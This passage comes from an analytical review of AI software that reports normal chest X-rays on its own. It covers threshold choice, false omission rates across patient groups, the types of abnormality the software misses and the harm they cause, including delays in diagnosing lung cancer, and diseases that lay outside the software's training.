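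The standard method works only if tightening the threshold can never make the error measure worse. The miss rate among abnormal films meets this condition, but the false omission rate, which is the share of signed reports that are wrong, does not. For example, if 2 of 150 signed reports are wrong, the rate is 1.3%. If a stricter threshold leaves 50 signed reports and 1 is wrong, the rate rises to 2% even though there is one fewer error.

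*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the theory to measures that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases, provided the sample is large relative to the number of thresholds considered. *Act or Defer* uses a related method to limit the share of errors among patients a model selects for immediate action. According to the paper, errors can concentrate in that group even if average accuracy is high. Signed reports are such a group, so a guarantee for them would be more useful to a hospital than one for all abnormal films.

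### The effect of how many films are abnormal

In the first Danish study, where 72% of films were abnormal, ChestLink missed 0.9% of the abnormal films, but 7.7% of its signed reports were wrong. In *Post-deployment performance of a deep learning algorithm*, AlJasmi, Ghonim and colleagues analysed 1,309,443 films of visa applicants from 33 centres in the United Arab Emirates, taken between January 2021 and June 2022. The applicants' median age was 35, and radiologists classed only 1.5% of the films as abnormal. The software, qXR version 2.1, missed a larger share of the abnormal films than ChestLink did, 3.8%, but only 0.08% of its normal results were wrong (737 of 936,478). Vasilev and colleagues, in their Moscow review, give 749 of 936,252, which they seem to have reconstructed from rounded percentages.

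The relationship is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of wrong reports for each correct one:

odds that a signed report is wrong = (share of abnormal films missed ÷ share of normal films signed) × (abnormal films ÷ normal films)

The ratio of wrong to correct reports is (0.9% ÷ 28.0%) × (1,100 ÷ 429), or about 0.083, for Denmark, from 10 wrong reports and 120 correct ones. For the visa centres, it is (3.8% ÷ 72.5%) × (19,602 ÷ 1,289,841), or about 0.0008. The first factor describes the software and differs little between the two studies (0.03 and 0.05). The second describes the patients and is almost 170 times as large in Denmark.

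qXR's false omission rate was about a hundredth of ChestLink's because the visa applicants were healthier than the Danish patients, not because the software was better. If each program had performed the same way in the other's setting, about 0.05% of ChestLink's signed reports would have been wrong at the visa centres, and about 12% of qXR's would have been wrong in the Danish hospitals.

The Emirati figure is also less certain than the study's size suggests. The reference standard was a single radiologist's report, and nobody reviewed the disagreements. The software was already in routine use, so the radiologists may have known its result. The 0.08% excludes findings that both the software and the radiologist missed. Five of the ten researchers worked for Qure.ai, which makes qXR.

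The next table shows the percentage of signed reports that would be wrong at the three settings from the Danish threshold study, in patient groups from earlier studies.

| Patients | Abnormal films | 99.9% sensitivity | 99.0% sensitivity | 98.0% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals, 2023 study | 72% | 0.8% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Finnish primary care | 52% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| American outpatients | 29% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
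| Korean health screening | 11% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Visa applicants | 1.5% | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.06% |

The table assumes that the software has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group, which is only roughly true. At the visa centres, qXR classed 78% of normal films as normal among people aged 18 to 35, but only 37% among those over 65. It also missed a smaller share of the older group's abnormal films (1.7% against 4.4%). A normal result was still five times as likely to be wrong in the older group (0.30% against 0.06%), because a larger share of their films were abnormal and the software cleared a smaller share of the normal ones.

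Sensitivity can also fall in healthier patients. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, tested a detection program on films from a Munich university hospital. At the default threshold, it found fluid around the lungs in 76.3% of affected inpatients but only 46.8% of affected outpatients. Outpatients may have smaller collections, which are harder to see. A hospital therefore can't rely on the formula's result if it combines a sensitivity measured on inpatients with the proportion of abnormal films at a GP clinic.

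### Emergency, inpatient, GP and screening films

Inpatient films are the least suitable for autonomous reporting. Most are abnormal, so the software can sign few of them, and those few reports are relatively likely to be wrong. In Munich, an estimated 46.5% of inpatients had fluid around the lungs, compared with 23.5% of outpatients. Nash and colleagues add that readers must distinguish expected postoperative changes from those that need urgent treatment, which is difficult without earlier films. A hospital that excluded inpatients would lose little automation.

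Emergency patients are also often ill, but a normal report within minutes can help a doctor decide whether to send someone home. That speed also makes mistakes dangerous, because a patient with a missed collapsed lung may leave the hospital. If emergency films resemble those in the first row of the table, only the strictest of the three settings keeps the false omission rate below 1%.

The compromise is hardest for GP films. Suppose a service takes 10,000 a year and 52% are abnormal, as in Finland. At 99.9% sensitivity, the software would sign about 1,180 films and miss about 4 findings. At 99.0%, it would sign about 2,310 and miss about 51. The looser setting nearly doubles the share of films the software signs but multiplies the misses by 12. Since a GP's patient may not have another film for months, the stricter setting is the better starting point, even if it makes the software much less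 useful to radiologists.

In screening, almost any threshold produces a low false omission rate. A program that reported every visa applicant's film as normal would be wrong only 1.5% of the time, but it would miss every case of tuberculosis. A screening service should therefore set the threshold based on the share of abnormal films the software misses, especially for the diseases it screens for.

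At the visa centres, Qure.ai's qXR software missed about 6% of abnormal films and cleared 76% of normal ones in the first half of 2021. Its threshold was changed in August, and in the second half of the year it missed about 2.4% and cleared about 71%. For every million applicants, this change would lead the software to catch about 550 more abnormal films and send about 54,000 more normal ones to radiologists, or roughly 100 extra readings for each additional abnormal film caught. The miss rate stayed between 2% and 3% in the first half of 2022, although a second adjustment in March complicates the comparison.

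A second Emirati programme claims a lower miss rate. *Population-scale cross-sectional observational study for AI-powered TB screening on one million CXRs* (Munjal, Al Mahrooqi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated AIRIS-TB, a model intended to report all films that have no findings. According to M42, the Abu Dhabi company that announced the results, the model missed 1.57% of abnormal films, compared with 1.85% for radiologists, and missed no tuberculosis cases (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI algorithm validated for tuberculosis screening*). The strength of the tuberculosis result depends on how many people had the disease, not on the million films. With 300 cases, for example, no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of 1%.

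### Who should set the threshold

Manufacturers usually choose the threshold. They have the most data and can set it before anyone tests the product, but they do not know how ill a particular hospital's patients are. *Beyond overall accuracy*, an article on tuberculosis screening, argues that no default is inherently right, because each one balances missed disease against the capacity to do further tests. In a programme in the Philippines, raising qXR's threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9% and the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%.

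Adjusting the threshold locally can help if the hospital uses the right rule. Rudolph and colleagues lowered the threshold until another percentage point of sensitivity would raise the share of flagged films by more than one point. For fluid around the lungs, this increased sensitivity among outpatients from 46.8% to 87.2%. The rule may suit software that assists a radiologist, but it is much too lenient for autonomous reporting, because the software still misses about one in eight outpatients with fluid around the lungs.

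Hospitals also have a conflict of interest. A department with a long backlog gains the most from a loose threshold, and its staff may not discover the resulting misses for months. Few hospitals have the thousands of reviewed abnormal films needed to show that a looser setting is safe.

Nash and colleagues want patients and referring doctors to help agree on safety thresholds, and want the software to meet the professional standards for human reporting. Such a requirement has to cover critical findings separately, because in the Danish results software with the same overall sensitivity as the radiologists missed twice as many critical findings as they did. It should also limit the false omission rate in each patient group, because a limit on sensitivity alone would have allowed ChestLink's rate of 7.7% in Denmark.

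A threshold can also be too strict. The software then flags many normal films, and Nash and colleagues warn that this may bias the radiologists who read them and lead to unnecessary investigations. A hospital could reduce this risk by putting unsigned films on the ordinary worklist without marking them as suspicious.

In one workable arrangement, a public or professional body would set the maximum error rates for each patient group. The manufacturer would supply the scores and results at several thresholds. The hospital would test the proposed setting on its own recent films, separately for GP, emergency and inpatient requests. The hospital could then choose a stricter threshold than the manufacturer's but not a looser one, and would repeat the test whenever the software version or X-ray equipment changed.

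## Which abnormalities were missed and how much they mattered

When software classes an abnormal chest X-ray as normal, the abnormality is usually faint, small or partly hidden behind another structure. Most researchers who consider these misses harmless judged them from the X-ray alone. An English trial that tracked patients to diagnosis supports their view for some findings but not others. Lung cancer rarely followed a missed enlarged heart, but it followed about one in five missed enlargements at the root of the lung.

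### The NHS silent trial

Storey and colleagues ran Annalise CXR Enterprise version 2.38 on 63,083 adult chest X-rays from five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. The software classed 50,661 (80%) as abnormal and 12,422 (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity was 35%.

The software and the radiologists agreed that about 11,670 films, 18.5% of the total, were normal. On about 750 others, the software found no abnormality but the report appeared to describe one. The team removed 412 cases in which language software had misread the report. If all of these were among the 750, about 340 real disagreements remained. Experts judged 31 of them clinically significant and the rest, about nine in ten, not significant. That proportion is nearly as high as in Oulu and Birmingham.

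The published miss rate of 0.05% is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 films. Among the 12,422 films that the software classed as normal, the rate is 0.25% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.17% to 0.35%). If all 340 disagreements counted as misses, the rate would be 2.7%. None of these figures includes abnormalities that both the software and the radiologist missed, because the experts reviewed only disagreements.

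For the same reason, a radiologist had reported an abnormality on each of the 31 films. If the software had issued its normal reports without a radiologist's review, it would have added 31 significant misses in a year, about one every 12 days. Storey and colleagues instead propose triage, under which a radiologist could still find these abnormalities, but later.

The trial's abstract describes most of the misses as "subtle or overlapping lesions" but does not give numbers for each disease. A lesion is an area of abnormal tissue, and on a flat image it may overlap with a rib, a blood vessel or the heart. A stricter threshold may catch a subtle lesion that scored just inside the cut-off for normal. It is less likely to catch a tumour that the heart hides almost completely, for which a side view or a CT scan would be more useful.

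### Serious misses in other studies

Dyer's 2021 study had fewer signed reports but a higher rate of serious errors. According to Keski-Filppula and colleagues, 4 of the 584 films the software classed as high-confidence normals showed a critical finding: one nodule, two masses and one consolidation. Three of the four could have been lung cancer. The critical misses made up 0.7% of the signed reports (confidence interval 0.2% to 1.7%). The false omission rate of 2.3% implies about 13 misses in total, so nearly a third were critical.

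In the Singapore study by Sridharan and colleagues (2024), Lunit INSIGHT CXR missed many more abnormal films, but the severity of the misses is less clear. According to the counts in Vasilev's review, 299 of the 5,989 films it classed as normal were abnormal. This 5% rate is best compared with the 2.7% in the NHS trial, because both include abnormalities of every kind.

Nash and colleagues cite the Singapore study among those with a sensitivity above 99%, but the counts in Vasilev's review imply about 97.7%. Both figures could be right if the higher one refers only to urgent films. According to the blog post *The AI Bouncer at the X-Ray Club*, the study did separate normal, non-urgent and urgent films. In that case most of the 299 misses were not urgent, but the total does not show how many were tumours and how many were old scars. The blog post also describes the study's 77% saving as a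 reduction in turnaround time, which is more plausible than a 77% saving in radiologists' time, as Vasilev's review reports.

The next table shows the misses that researchers considered significant, urgent or critical, as a rate per 1,000 films the software classed as normal.

| Study | Software | Films classed as normal | Serious misses | Per 1,000 | What the software missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
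| Moscow programme, 2024 | Three Russian programs | 315,491 | 290 | 0.9 | Mostly infiltration or consolidation |
| Birmingham preview, 2024 | ChestLink | 9,821 | 15 | 1.5 | Not described |
| Storey and colleagues, 2026 | Annalise CXR Enterprise 2.38 | 12,422 | 31 | 2.5 | Mostly subtle or overlapping lesions |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues, 2022 | ChestLink | 1,701 | 9 | 5.3 | Slightly enlarged hearts, faint opacities, a little fluid |
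| Dyer, 2021 | – | 584 | 4 | 6.8 | Two masses, a nodule, a consolidation |
| Plesner, 2023 | ChestLink 2.6 | 130 | 1 | 7.7 | Faint pneumonia |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024 | Lunit INSIGHT CXR3 (3.1.4.4), strict threshold | 314 | 4 | 12.7 | Included a mass at the root of the lung |

The rates in the table can't be used to rank the products because they come from different settings. The two highest come from the Danish and Dutch hospitals, where specialists read every film and about 70% of films were abnormal. The lowest comes from people attending preventive check-ups. The two highest rates are also imprecise. One miss among 130 films is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0.2 to 42 per 1,000.

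### Which missed findings precede lung cancer

Woznitza and colleagues' trial of qXR version 4.0 shows how often cancer followed each type of miss. Thoracic radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed films on which qXR and the report disagreed, and the team later counted the lung cancers. In the table, a "missed" finding is one the reviewers confirmed but qXR did not mark.

| Finding | Confirmed by reviewers | Missed by qXR | Missed findings followed by lung cancer |
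|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged hilum (root of the lung) | 355 | 169 (48%) | 33 (19.5%) |
| Cavity | 75 | 35 (47%) | 5 (14.3%) |
| Widened mediastinum (space between the lungs) | 255 | 182 (71%) | 17 (9.3%) |
| Nodule | 1,649 | 343 (21%) | 20 (5.8%) |
| Fluid around the lung or a blunted angle | 2,219 | 284 (13%) | 4 (1.4%) |
| Opacity | 9,326 | 1,395 (15%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Enlarged heart | 2,224 | 799 (36%) | 4 (0.5%) |
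| Collapsed lung | 14 | 3 (21%) | 0 |

Software would not necessarily have signed off all of these films as normal, because qXR may have marked something else on the same film. One patient can also appear in several rows. But the differences between rows are large. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer after 0.6% of all films in the trial, so a missed opacity or enlarged heart carried roughly the average risk. A missed enlargement of the hilum carried about 30 times that risk.

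Radiologists have trouble with the same part of the chest. *Chest radiographs and the elusive lung cancer* covered 189 patients whose cases a hospital trust's cancer team considered over three months. Of these, 58 had had a chest X-ray reported as normal in the previous two years. In 27 of the 58, reviewers found an abnormality where the cancer later appeared. About 70% of the lesions were central, behind the heart, diaphragm, collarbones or mediastinum. The reviewers presumably knew where to look, which makes a faint tumour much easier to see.

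The study concludes that one in 1,409 films reported as normal contains a visible lung cancer. However, that figure comes from dividing all 38,049 films the trust took in three months by 27. If half of those films had normal reports, the rate among normal reports would be about one in 700.

Delay can be particularly harmful with a central tumour, which may block an airway or grow into a large blood vessel and become impossible to remove. The mass at the root of the lung was therefore probably the most worrying of the four urgent findings missed in the Dutch study.

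### Nodules, pneumonia and other misses

Most small nodules are harmless, but a cancerous one may spread before the patient's next X-ray. In the English trial, about one missed nodule in 17 preceded a lung cancer diagnosis. Radiologists also miss nodules more often than most other important findings, though that doesn't make the software's errors less serious for patients. Nodules made up 25 of the 35 overlooked abnormalities that Topff and colleagues confirmed in Dutch hospitals.

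Missing faint consolidation can cause harm sooner, because it may be pneumonia and a doctor who receives a normal report might delay antibiotics or look for another cause of the symptoms. Keski-Filppula and colleagues reply that doctors treat mild pneumonia largely according to the patient's condition, and that radiologists often disagree about faint consolidation. This is reasonable if a doctor has just examined a patient with a fever, but less reassuring in a check-up, where an ill person may see no doctor until the result arrives. Persistent consolidation can also hide a tumour, so a patient who does not recover needs another X-ray even if the first was reported as normal.

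A slightly enlarged heart is rarely an emergency unless there is fluid around it, which is uncommon. Keski-Filppula and colleagues also attach little importance to a small amount of fluid around the lungs, but they were mainly considering immediate danger. Over months, untreated heart failure can put a patient in hospital, though a GP may diagnose it from breathlessness or swollen legs without an X-ray. Fluid around the lungs can be an early sign of cancer, which may be why cancer followed these misses more than twice as often as it followed the average X-ray.

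A missed rib fracture usually means untreated pain, but a broken rib can puncture the lung, and a fracture without an injury may be a sign of cancer in the bone. Radiologists also miss fractures, including the one that the Danish software missed at every threshold. Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023) used software to check radiologists' past reports at an English trust and found a missed rib fracture rate of 0.02%, though this depends on what the software could detect.

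Misplaced lines can cause harm within hours. A catheter in the wrong vein may deliver a drug to the wrong place or damage the vessel. In the Danish threshold study, the software and the original radiologist both missed a possibly misplaced line. Most patients with new lines are on wards and have bedside X-rays, which ChestLink cannot sign off. Restricting the software to outpatients X-rayed upright would therefore prevent most such errors.

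### Would a radiologist have missed the same films?

In a 2022 study by Dyer and colleagues, the software red dot version 2.2 classed 751 films as high-confidence normals, of which 28 were abnormal. Two radiologists had first read each film independently, and a third settled any disagreement. For each of the 28 abnormal films, one of the first two radiologists had seen nothing wrong. Dyer and colleagues use this overlap with human errors to argue that the software's mistakes are acceptable. Their published examples show faint consolidation, a curved spine and a 2 mm nodule.

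Both of the first readers found an abnormality on 1,724 films, and red dot reported none of them as normal. This is good evidence that the software avoided obvious mistakes. By the rule of three, its true miss rate on such films is probably below 0.2%. The software missed 5% of the 534 abnormal films on which one reader had seen nothing wrong.

But on each of the 28 films, the other reader had seen something wrong. If a hospital had chosen one of the two at random to report each film, that radiologist would have caught about 14 of the 28 abnormalities. Letting red dot sign the 751 reports would have added about 14 missed findings, or 1.9% of the total. This isn't visible in the paper's comparison of false omission rates, in which the software did much better than the radiologists, because the radiologists' rate covers far more films, including the difficult ones that red dot left unsigned.

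A finding can matter even when radiologists disagree about it. On 59 films, at least one of the first readers missed a nodule or mass. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that these errors could be clinically significant if the patients turned out to have lung cancer, but they did not know what happened to the patients.

The overlap between the software's misses and radiologists' misses also varies with the reference standard. In the first Danish study, ChestLink missed one critical finding, which the radiologist had also missed. The NHS silent trial could detect the software's misses only on films where radiologists had reported an abnormality, so they had done so on all 31 films with significant misses. A hospital can't assume from one study that its own radiologists would have made the same mistakes as the software.

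### Patients followed to a diagnosis

Keski-Filppula and colleagues judged, without CT scans or follow-up, that ChestLink's misses in Oulu would lead to "effectively no compromise on patient safety". Woznitza and colleagues followed patients long enough to compare delays among the 558 who had lung cancer.

| Original report | qXR result | Patients | Median days from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
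| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The 22 patients in the second row are the most relevant to autonomous reporting. qXR found nothing on their X-rays, but a radiologist or radiographer reported an abnormality. Doctors diagnosed these patients' cancer almost as quickly as when both had found an abnormality, and chance could explain the 12-day difference. If qXR had reported these X-rays as normal without human review, and the patients had waited as long as those in the last row, their median delay would have risen by about four months.

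In the trial, 86 patients with lung cancer had a normal report. If the software had signed off every film it classed as normal, that number would have risen by about a quarter to 108, made up of 55 patients whose cancer the software missed and 53 whose cancer only the human readers missed. This assumes that the human readers would have reported the other films as they did in the trial.

The four-month estimate may be too high, because tumours that a radiologist could see may have been larger than those in the last row and might have caused symptoms that brought the patients back sooner. But a larger tumour also needs treating sooner. The researchers compared delays between the four groups, not survival or cancer stage, so the trial cannot show how many of the 22 would have lost a chance of cure.

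A lung cancer can be diagnosed late without anyone having made a mistake. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England's health service, examined delays after missed findings on GP patients' chest X-rays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) cites that investigation's warning that up to 20% of lung cancers cannot be detected on an X-ray. Some of the 33 cancers that both readers missed were probably undetectable for this reason.

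The 53 patients in the third row count in the software's favour. Arjun Nair, a radiologist who worked on the trial, considers them the most interesting group and wants to know whether their films have something in common (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*). The team knew of only a few cases in which the person reporting the film had definitely made an error. Software that signs off normal films would not help these patients directly, because their films would still go to a radiologist.

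Bramley and colleagues instead started with diagnosed lung cancers, linking Greater Manchester's lung cancer registry to its X-ray archive. They selected 1,282 patients who had a chest X-ray within six months of diagnosis and a report describing an abnormality that needed follow-up. They then ran Annalise version 2.1, which looks for 124 findings, and tested which of these should move an X-ray up the queue.

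| Findings that trigger priority | Cancers not flagged, of 1,282 | GP films flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 118 (9.2%) | 10.8% |
| 32 | 53 (4.1%) | 21.6% |
| 41 | 35 (2.7%) | 37.9% |

An unflagged film may still show a finding that does not trigger priority, so the software would not necessarily class it as normal. But radiologists had reported something on all 1,282 films, so if the software had reported any of the 35 cancers as normal, that would have been an additional miss. The study cannot show how the software performs on tumours that radiologists overlook, because the researchers excluded those patients.

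The two English studies give similar estimates of missed cancers. If 1% of GP films show a detectable lung cancer, as Bramley and colleagues assume, the widest setting leaves about 27 cancers unflagged per 100,000 films. The 22 cancers that only qXR missed are about 24 per 100,000. Woznitza and colleagues put the number of chest X-rays from primary care in England at about 2.2 million a year, above the 1.9 million in the latest provisional NHS counts. At 2.2 million, these rates would mean roughly 520 to 600 patients with missed cancers a year. Neither product was set to select only high-confidence normal films, so software with a stricter threshold should miss fewer. Even so, given these estimates, it is hard to argue that misses are generally harmless.

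Follow-up reveals missed cancers only if the analysis includes patients who later become ill. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) used at least two years of follow-up to confirm that 5,784 examinations were normal. To count false alarms, the team limited this group to participants who had remained free of lung cancer and other chest abnormalities. This would have excluded anyone whose cancer the original readers had missed.

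### Age, sex, ethnicity and hospital

The software tends to report fewer films as normal among the patients most likely to have lung cancer. In Greater Manchester, the cancer patients were 71 on average, compared with 60 for GP patients in general, and Red dot reported very few films of people in their seventies as normal. This protects older patients from wrong normal reports, but few of them get a faster report.

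The software's normal reports may be less reliable for older people. Red dot's false omission rate was 1.4% among patients aged 18 to 30 and 6.2% among those in their sixties, though the confidence intervals overlap. None of its normal reports on patients in their seventies were wrong, but there were only about 26 of them, so the true rate could still be above 10%. In the much larger Emirati visa study, which tested qXR, normal results were also more often wrong in older people.

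About 3.2% of the reports red dot signed for men were wrong, compared with 4.2% of those for women, a difference well within chance. Establishing a difference of one percentage point at these rates would take about 5,500 signed reports for each sex, and Dyer and colleagues had about 315 for men and 429 for women. Their finding of no significant variation therefore rules out only large differences.

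Two of the nine English sites accounted for 22 of the 28 misses but fewer than half of the signed reports. The false omission rate was 6.3% at these two sites and 1.5% at the other seven combined. This is partly because about 63% of films at the two sites were abnormal, a larger share than at most of the others. The method could not calculate a confidence interval for sites without any misses, which makes differences between sites easy to overlook. One site had no misses in 121 signed reports, which suggests that its rate really was lower than the 6.6% at the worst site.

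The type of X-ray machine may also matter. Red dot's signed reports were wrong for 6.4% of films from Samsung equipment and for none of the roughly 117 films from Carestream equipment. Hospitals often buy many machines from one manufacturer, so this could reflect differences between their patients instead. In the first Danish study, sensitivity was above 96% at all four hospitals, but their false omission rates could still have differed widely.

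Ethnicity is the largest gap. Nash and colleagues write that some studies found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups, and that what counts as a normal film may vary with ethnicity. Dyer and colleagues had no data on ethnicity or socio-economic status. They cite research showing that software can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, so a program could treat groups differently even if nobody gave it that information. The overall miss rate would not reveal this. If 10% of a hospital's abnormal films came from a minority group and the software missed 3% of those but 1% of the others, the overall rate would be only 1.2%.

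## Diseases the software was never trained to recognise

Software may score a film as clearly normal when the patient has a disease it was never trained to recognise. A stricter threshold does little to prevent these misses, because the films tend to score well within the normal range. Many of these diseases are also rare, so a study of several thousand films may not include any cases of a particular one.

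### How an unlabelled disease gets a normal score

Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, the software that Schalekamp and colleagues tested, scores each film for ten findings: partly collapsed lung, consolidation, fibrosis, calcification, nodules, an enlarged heart, a widened mediastinum, fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax and free air in the abdomen. The film's normality score is 100 minus the highest of these scores. A film whose only abnormality resembles none of the ten therefore scores near 0 for every finding and near 100 for normality.

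All ten scores may be correct even when the film is abnormal. A patient with a tumour in a rib, for example, may have no consolidation, fluid or pneumothorax. The mistake is to treat a film as normal because it shows none of the ten findings.

A listed finding can also cover less than its name suggests. Lunit's software scores widening of the mediastinum, but only in the upper part. Schalekamp and colleagues think this may be why it missed the mass at the root of the left lung, which lay lower down. A hospital that read only the names of the ten findings might have assumed that the software covered such masses. Software can also miss findings that its list does cover. qXR marks enlargement of the lung root, but it missed 48% of the confirmed cases in the English trial.

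The Dutch radiologists classed five kinds of finding as critical. The software scores two of them, pneumothorax and free air in the abdomen, but not air in the mediastinum, air under the skin or a misplaced line. It still classed none of the 19 critical films as normal, perhaps because some of them also showed a finding it does score. Lunit did not design this version to identify normal films, and its certificate does not cover that use.

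### Longer lists

Oxipit's ChestEye detects 75 findings. The Danish threshold study used Annalise's Enterprise CXR version 2.2, according to AuntMinnie. That software detects up to 124 findings, of which the developer considers 39 unremarkable. That leaves 85, which is the number of predictions the vendor combined into each film's score. In the studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, the number of abnormal categories ranged from 9 to 75, though some papers did not specify it.

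A longer list leaves fewer diseases uncovered, but every added finding is another chance to flag a normal film. Suppose each score exceeds its cut-off on 1% of normal films, independently of the others. The share of normal films that stay below the cut-off on all *k* scores is then

0.99ᵏ

If the software checks for each finding independently and each check wrongly flags 1% of normal films, it would clear 90% of normal films with 10 findings, 47% with 75 and 43% with 85. In practice, false alarms tend to fall on the same films, so the loss would be smaller. Still, a developer who adds many rare findings must either accept that the software reports fewer films on its own or loosen some of the cut-offs. Rare findings also provide few training examples.

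### Google's test on tuberculosis and COVID-19

A classifier that gives a single "abnormal" score does not need a list of diseases. In *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs*, Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2020) trained one at Google on 250,066 films from hospitals in five Indian cities. They removed all known tuberculosis cases, and the films dated from 2010 to January 2018, so none could show COVID-19. They then tested the classifier on both diseases. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

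| Test films | Films | Patients with the disease | AUC | Films classed as normal | Of these, from patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, Shenzhen | 462 | 241 | 0.95 | 199 | about 24 |
| Tuberculosis, Maryland | 133 | 53 | 0.97 | 51 | about 1 |
| COVID-19, first Chicago hospital | 1,819 | 583 | 0.68 | 109 | about 16 |
| COVID-19, second Chicago hospital | 605 | 290 | 0.65 | 59 | about 26 |

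The classifier did very well on tuberculosis, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Tuberculosis commonly causes opacities, cavities and scarring, as do other lung diseases in the training films, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise these features without a tuberculosis label.

The COVID-19 result is much worse, but it is a poor measure of whether the classifier overlooked visible disease. Nabulsi and colleagues compared infected patients with patients who tested negative, of whom 25% at one hospital and 32% at the other had some other abnormality on the film. Many infected people have a normal chest X-ray. Even a perfect detector of abnormal films would therefore have ranked many of these patients wrongly. Radiologists who read the same films identified only 55% and 53% of the infected patients.

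The thresholds were also easier to set than they would be for a truly unknown disease. For each disease, the team aimed for a sensitivity of 95% and chose the threshold on 200 separate films from the first site, which included 95 tuberculosis patients or 65 COVID-19 patients. A hospital can't tune its software to a disease that nobody has thought of. For COVID-19, meeting the target also meant catching patients whose films may have shown nothing, which made the threshold so cautious that the software classed only 6% and 10% of the films as normal.

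Nabulsi and colleagues also simulated what would happen if radiologists never saw the films that the software classed as normal. In Shenzhen, this lowered the radiologists' sensitivity for tuberculosis by about two percentage points, which means they missed roughly five more patients. The software itself missed about 24 patients, but the radiologists would have missed most of them too. In Maryland, the radiologists missed no additional patients in the simulation.

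Vasilev and colleagues left the tuberculosis and COVID-19 films out of the Moscow review's pooled sensitivity of 97.8% because each set had a single target disease.

### Findings outside the usual categories

The supplement to the Google paper contains a result that is more relevant to signed reports. The team grouped abnormal films as "other" if they showed something outside the analysis's list of findings, such as a mass near the root of the lung, or if the radiologists agreed that something was wrong but not on what it was.

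In the American test set, 58 of the 578 abnormal films showed diseases the software was never trained to recognise. The software classed about 13 of the 58 (22%) as normal, compared with about 16 of the other 520 (3%), so one-tenth of the abnormal films accounted for nearly half of the misses. In the Indian test set, which came from the same hospitals as the training data, the software missed only 5% of 377 such films.

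The training films may well have included similar abnormalities, since the developers labelled a film "abnormal" whatever the cause. But a single classifier learns little from a condition that is rare in its training data. For example, a disease present in 1 of 10,000 films would appear in about 25 of the 250,066 training films.

Radiologists did worse on this group. Working from the image alone, two of them recognised 47% and 50% of the "other" films as abnormal in the American set and about 30% in the Indian set. They also raised far fewer false alarms on normal films, so this comparison has the same weakness as that in the first Danish study. It still suggests that unusual findings are hard for both radiologists and the software.

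### Experiments that withheld diseases

A more direct test is to remove known diseases from the training data, then test the software on films that show them. Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) did this in *CheXseen*, at Stanford, with a collection of 224,316 films. They kept three common findings in the training data (consolidation, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart) and withheld six others, including pneumothorax, fractures and lung lesions. They then tested the networks on 500 examinations.

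| Training | AUC, films with only withheld diseases | AUC, films with both kinds of disease |
|---|---|---|
| All films, all labels | 0.957 | 0.999 |
| All films, six disease labels deleted | 0.957 | 0.999 |
| Films with the six diseases removed | 0.937 | 0.997 |

Removing a disease from training made almost no difference when it appeared alongside a disease the network had been trained on. When it appeared alone, the network scored a diseased film as less abnormal than a disease-free one in 6.3% of comparisons, up from 4.3% when the disease was included in training. These figures imply a 0.020 drop in AUC, which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased film as more abnormal than a disease-free one. But a separate table in the paper gives the drop as 0.035.

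Shi and colleagues conclude that networks tend to classify unseen diseases as "no disease", but they reported AUCs rather than how often this happened at a given threshold. An AUC averages performance over all thresholds, whereas autonomous reporting uses only the lowest scores. Performance in that range may therefore fall sharply even when the AUC falls only slightly.

The second row of the table is the most useful for developers. Deleting the names of the six diseases did not worsen detection as long as the films stayed in the training set, because the network could still learn that these films were not disease-free. Training films that show a disease and carry the label "abnormal" apparently protect patients more than a named category for that disease does. This favours training on large, unselected archives, although they do not help with a new disease or one so rare that even a large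 archive contains only a handful of cases.

The withheld diseases were also fairly common, and some resemble the three that remained. Shi and colleagues did not test anything as unfamiliar as air in the mediastinum, their example of a serious condition that the commonly used public collections do not label.

A more recent competition, described in *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used less common findings. It gave teams about 143,000 films labelled for 30 findings, but not for enlarged lymph nodes, bullae (large air pockets in the lung), goitre, infarction, thin bones or scoliosis. The best team scored an AUC of 0.93 on the 30 labelled findings and 0.81 on the other six. The second and third teams scored 0.67 and 0.59 on those six, and the rest were close to chance.

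Even the winner did poorly when its scores were converted into yes-or-no decisions. At a fixed cut-off, its F1 score (which combines the share of findings a program detects with the share of its alarms that are correct) was 0.12 for the unlabelled findings. Three teams whose ranking was no better than chance had higher F1 scores. Dong and colleagues regard the detection of rare conditions outside the training labels as an unsolved problem.

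The organisers' second paper, *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), describes this task as a realistic version of clinical use. It is easier in one important respect, because the teams knew which six findings to look for. Every test film also showed at least one of the six, so the programs had to distinguish a goitre from scoliosis, for example, but never from a normal film. Software that signs reports has to make that second distinction. A result of 0.81 therefore does not show how many of these patients would have received a normal report.

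### Rare forms of a familiar disease

Software trained to recognise a disease can still fail to recognise some forms of it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). One label covers several groups of films that look different, and good results on the largest group hide poor results on a small one.

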